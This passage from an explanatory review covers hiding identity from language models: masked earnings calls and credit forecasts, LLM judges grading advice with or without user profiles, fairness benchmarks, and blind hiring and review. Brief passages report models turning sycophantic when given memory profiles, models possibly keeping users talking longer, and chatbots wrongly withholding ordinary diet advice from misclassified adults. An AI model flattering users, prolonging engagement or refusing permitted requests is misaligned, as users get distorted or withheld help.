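GPT-4o-mini read each call and estimated the chance that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. With the original text, an increase of one standard deviation in this estimate was associated with a 6.1-point increase in the actual chance of a downgrade. The table compares this result with the results from two ways of masking, and shows how often GPT-4o-mini could still name the company.

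| Text | Increase in downgrade risk (points) | Companies identified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 | – |
| A program replaces names, numbers and dates | 4.7 | 66.9% |
| A language model masks details and paraphrases if needed | 4.9 | 9.0% |

Masking therefore removed about a fifth of the signal. The simpler method removed at least as much as the more thorough one and still left two-thirds of the companies identifiable. GPT-4o and o3-mini also predicted downgrades less well from text masked with the simpler method.

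The figure rose to 5.8 points when the program left in place either the numbers and dates or the names of people and organisations. Wu and colleagues attribute about three-fifths of the loss to the model interpreting the same passages differently, and the rest to it relying on different passages.

Other work found that masking did less damage. According to a seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile, researchers had a language model mask and paraphrase more than 500,000 financial news articles until another model could not name the company. Judgments of whether the news was good or bad based on the masked text matched those based on the original more than 90% of the time, and predicted returns about as well.

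The two findings are compatible. In a study by Wu and colleagues, masking weakened the relationship between the tone of earnings calls and share returns by only about 6%. A reader can often tell whether news is good without knowing which company it concerns, but judging the company's credit risk takes more context.

### When a name is informative or easy to guess

Some names describe the thing they identify. A drug whose name ends in "-mab" is a monoclonal antibody, and a systematic chemical name gives a molecule's structure. Cuccarese advises against hiding such names, because replacing them with codes would remove that information. An analyst could also replace the name and state the relevant fact separately, as in "Drug_07, a monoclonal antibody". In the layoffs example, "a profitable technology company is cutting 5% of its staff" would keep most of the context.

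Each added fact makes it easier to guess the name behind a code, just as an applicant's college can reveal their race. For example, a smartphone company worth $3 trillion is recognizable as Apple even when a code replaces its name. Giving a range instead of an exact value helps, but it makes the data less precise.

Long texts are especially hard to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen with the names, numbers, places and dates masked, and it identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also recognised every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Companies are much harder to identify from price data. When Zhu and colleagues asked ten recent models to identify masked Chinese shares, the best model had the right company among its five guesses only 10.2% of the time.

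An analyst can test a masked text by asking another model to name the company. If it guesses correctly, the masking has failed. A wrong guess doesn't prove that the masking worked, because a model may still use what it remembers about the industry or the period without identifying the company, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out. They recommend testing forecasts only on events from after a model's training ended, which also avoids the information loss from masking. But each new model usually has a later cutoff, which leaves less data to test it on.

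## Judging whether advice is safe without knowing who asked

Masking a company's name can make a forecast less accurate, because the same layoffs mean different things at different firms. Judging personal advice without knowing who asked has the same problem, with higher stakes. Suppose a healthy adult and a 17-year-old who has only recently returned to a normal weight after anorexia both ask a chatbot how to lose weight without joining a gym or paying for a diet plan.

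*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a reply that would suit the adult. It recommends losing up to a pound a week, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist every two weeks. If progress stalls, it suggests cutting another 150 to 200 calories a day. For someone recovering from anorexia, this kind of tracking can trigger a relapse. The reply does advise people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only in the last line, after the teenager has read the whole plan.

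Missing information can do harm at two points. The chatbot had no information about the teenager's anorexia, so it couldn't adapt its advice. A model judge that checks the reply without seeing the teenager's profile will probably approve it.

### Graders who don't know the user

Kempermann and colleagues measured how much a judge's safety rating depends on seeing the user's profile. They used Reddit posts to write 48 questions about health and personal finance that revealed nothing about the person asking. Professionals in the two fields invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, with and without a profile. A 5 means "safe" and a 3 means "somewhat unsafe".

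The table shows average scores for health advice. Within each row, the answers are the same and only the judge's knowledge of the user differs.

| Model that answered | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

Scores for financial advice fell by a similar amount, about 1.8 points, for the most vulnerable users and rose by about 0.7 for the least vulnerable.

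Part of the drop may come from the grading instructions, which allowed o3 to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. That rule alone could explain up to half of the two-point fall in health scores. No experts checked the scores, and at least one of the paper's examples is debatable. A gig worker with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the reply suggests putting the money in a savings account, where it would earn far less than the debt costs, but the reply's next step is to pay off high-interest debt. A drop is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

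### Telling the model about the user

Users often mention some of their circumstances when they ask for advice. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the user's profile to each question. When the judge had the full profile, adding five facts raised the score for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile.

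The choice of facts made little difference. The researchers asked 100 regular chatbot users per topic which facts they would probably mention, and ten professionals per topic which facts they would need. For health questions, the users' and professionals' top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts. This overlap is encouraging, although people may share less in practice than they say they would.

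In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how context about the user affects the answers themselves. They built 14,000 scenarios in areas such as health, relationships and money, each with up to ten facts about the user, such as age, profession and emotional state. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered with and without these facts. The average rating rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5 when the models had the facts.

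This figure probably overstates the gain in safety. The rating combined sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the answer fitted the user's circumstances. A model can hardly fit its answer to circumstances it doesn't know, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

A model may also receive the relevant facts and fail to act on them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested this by putting user profiles in the system prompt. The best of 16 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 32.2 out of 100 for safety towards the particular user. GPT-4o scored 20.5 and GPT-4o mini 4.1. All of these models are now at least two years old.

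### Real health conversations

The studies above used invented users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, October 2026) repeated the comparison with real ones. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. For 5,657 health conversations, the user had revealed relevant information in an earlier conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored these conversations with and without that information, using the scale from Kempermann and colleagues. A score of 3 or below counted as high-risk.

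| Country | Conversations | High-risk without the user's history | High-risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the conversations that looked acceptable in isolation were rated high-risk once the judge had the user's history. Between 6% and 10% of those first rated high-risk changed to acceptable. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, where the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in every country. Fasting or heavy lifting is fine for most people, but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

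One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without the history, and found a specific fault in each. That supports the scores given without the history more than those given with it. A long list of illnesses might make a judge stricter whatever the advice, and rescoring the conversations with a stranger's history would show how large this effect is. The study also has no information on whether anyone came to harm. ChatGPT could not remember earlier conversations when it launched in 2022, so in some cases it could not have used the history.

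Newer models were not reliably safer. Even without the history, the high-risk share rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't say why, but they suggest newer models may refuse less and keep people talking longer.

### What a profile costs

A chatbot can use a health history only if someone collects and stores it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that profiling users for safety could enable mass surveillance, and that a system may harm people it misclassifies. A chatbot that mistakes an adult for someone with an eating disorder might withhold ordinary diet advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest keeping profiles on the user's device, deleting them after a time, or letting the user control them.

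Profiles can also make a model less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how harmless personal memories can lead an agent to treat a harmful request as legitimate. Memory profiles made several models more indulgent in the sycophancy tests described earlier.

One way to limit this would be to give the profile to a separate safety checker and withhold it from the model that writes the answer. The checker could add a warning or send the answer back, and the answering model couldn't use the profile to flatter the user. *SaplingGuard* (2026) describes a similar safety system for teenagers. It uses the teenager's profile and latest message to look up possible risks, and the profile became more useful as the conversation went on. Whether enough of the benefit would remain if the answering model couldn't see the profile still needs testing, because some answers, such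 as a diet plan for someone recovering from anorexia, need more than an extra warning.

### Questions where groups differ

Some questions are about the attribute that a designer might want to hide. Suppose a clothing shop bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, and someone asks whether it can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion, so the shop may refuse the cap but generally not the hijab. Replacing both with "a head covering" would make the question unanswerable. The redaction method that keeps relevant identity details is meant to avoid this mistake.

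The example comes from *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), for which Wang, Phan and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions about social groups. The correct answer singles out one group in half of the questions and treats both groups alike in the rest. The questions cover subjects including law, religion, employment and offensive language, but not medical differences.

Wang and colleagues use two measures. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ. It also wrongly singles out a group in 300 of 1,000 questions where they don't. Its difference awareness is

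600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%,

and its contextual awareness, which falls when the model sees differences that aren't there, is

600 ÷ (600 + 300) ≈ 67%.

A model that always treats groups alike has a difference awareness of zero.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o had near-perfect scores on two established fairness tests but seldom scored above 75% on either of the new measures. The older tests mostly reward a model for ignoring groups. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them without recognising any differences between groups.

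More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling three of the larger models to be unbiased lowered their difference awareness on nearly every set of questions. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answer "neither" when told to be unbiased. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to report differences where there were none.

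Half of the questions depend on values as well as facts. Some assume that employers should try to recruit more Black Americans into jobs where they are underrepresented. A low score on those questions may reflect a disagreement about policy. The legal questions are better evidence that models make mistakes by treating groups alike.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had models first decide whether group differences should matter, then answer the question. In October 2026 they tested this two-step method on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, using the four sets of questions that depend on values. The method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

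But that measure ignores the questions where groups should be treated alike, so a model can raise its score by always answering that differences matter. Llama 3 8B gave that answer to at least 98.9% of the questions in every set, though it was correct for only half. GPT-5.6 Luna was inconsistent, giving that answer to 97% of the questions about affirmative action but only 11% of those about cultural appropriation. On two of the four sets, giving the models the correct answer to the first step barely changed their final answers.

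Training may work better than prompting. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) created about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it shouldn't, they trained the model to give equally good answers to both prompts. Their method reduced unwanted differences between answers without lowering overall answer quality, and the models still adapted when race or gender was relevant. Ordinary training to improve answers had made the unwanted differences larger. This approach withholds nothing from the model, but somebody has to decide in advance which differences between prompts are relevant.

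### When anonymous CVs hurt minority applicants

Hiding identity can also backfire with human recruiters. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon evaluated a programme run by the French public employment service. Firms volunteered to take part, and the service randomly sent them either ordinary CVs or CVs without names. Firms that received anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

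The economists suggest that firms that volunteer to try anonymous CVs may already favour minority applicants, and anonymity stops them from doing so. Recruiters may also make allowances for minority candidates, such as overlooking a gap in work history if they suspect that discrimination caused it. They can't do this when the name is hidden. The result may therefore not apply to firms that discriminate against minorities, which had little reason to volunteer.

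In the conference trial with 657 papers, Uchida found that hiding names essentially closed the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers. Blind scores predicted citations and publication over the next five years as well as the other scores did, so hiding names didn't make the selection worse. Reviewers who saw names in that trial favoured people who already had an advantage, whereas the French firms may have been favouring people who lacked one. An organisation should find out whom its judges favour before it hides information from them. This applies to language models too, since several in the hiring tests favoured Black and female applicants.

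### Revealing only the relevant facts

A designer can also pass on a few facts and hide the rest. For the weight-loss question, a model needs to know about the user's anorexia and age, but not their name or religion. The professionals in Kempermann and colleagues' study ranked health first for questions about diet, followed by age, family situation, income and gender.

The best evidence for this approach comes from Wu and colleagues, who built a system that asks the user for the most useful facts before it answers. Having the system wait until it had enough information raised the average rating from 2.86 to 3.56, and choosing the questions carefully raised it to 3.77. By asking only 2.7 questions on average, the system achieved roughly three-quarters of the improvement that came from supplying the whole profile.

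It isn't always clear which facts are relevant. When Kempermann and colleagues asked professionals to rank facts for questions about drinking and other risky habits, the professionals' agreement was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed list of facts would probably leave out something important for some users.

### Judging first and unblinding later

Another compromise is to hide a detail until the judge has committed to a view. The theoretical computer science conference described earlier did this with authors' names, and few reviewers changed their scores after seeing the names. Shah's figures suggest that the names did not cause most of those changes. Reviewers who already knew who the authors were changed 6 of 110 scores (5.5%), and those who had no idea changed 19 of 254 (7.5%). If the names had caused most of the changes, the second group should have changed its scores much more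 often.

The names did slightly affect how reviewers described their own expertise. Reviewers tended to claim more expertise after accepting a paper from a highly ranked institution or rejecting one from a lower-ranked institution. The study had no comparison group that never saw the names, so it can't show whether the delay made decisions fairer. The delay was popular, though, and most of the 200 survey respondents wanted some form of anonymity.

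A model could write advice, such as a diet plan, before it sees the user's profile, then revise it afterwards. If both versions were saved, the developer could see what the profile changed. If the revision only added a warning about eating disorders, the profile would have been useful, but if it also dropped a criticism of the user, the developer would have reason to suspect flattery. This order suits decisions that the model can still change, so it would be little help if the user had already read the first version.

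### Keeping identity for audits

An organisation can hide identity from the judge and still keep a record of it elsewhere. In the earlier rowing-club example, an employer that had deleted its records of applicants' groups could not have discovered how unequal its interview rates were.

Uchida had both blind and ordinary scores for each paper, so the blind scores could serve as a measure of the quality of its content. Uchida also asked reviewers to predict how papers would do and how good the talks would be. Reviewers were too pessimistic about students' papers and expected students to give worse talks, and these beliefs explained the whole score gap between students and senior researchers. They did not explain the gap between institutions, which looked more like a plain preference for prestigious ones.

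The two gaps may need different remedies. Showing reviewers how well students' papers have done in the past might correct their pessimism, but it would do little about a preference for prestigious institutions. Hiding the institution is a more promising remedy for that. The same comparison is easy to run on a model judge, since a program can request both scores for every case and keep the identities in a file that the judge never receives.
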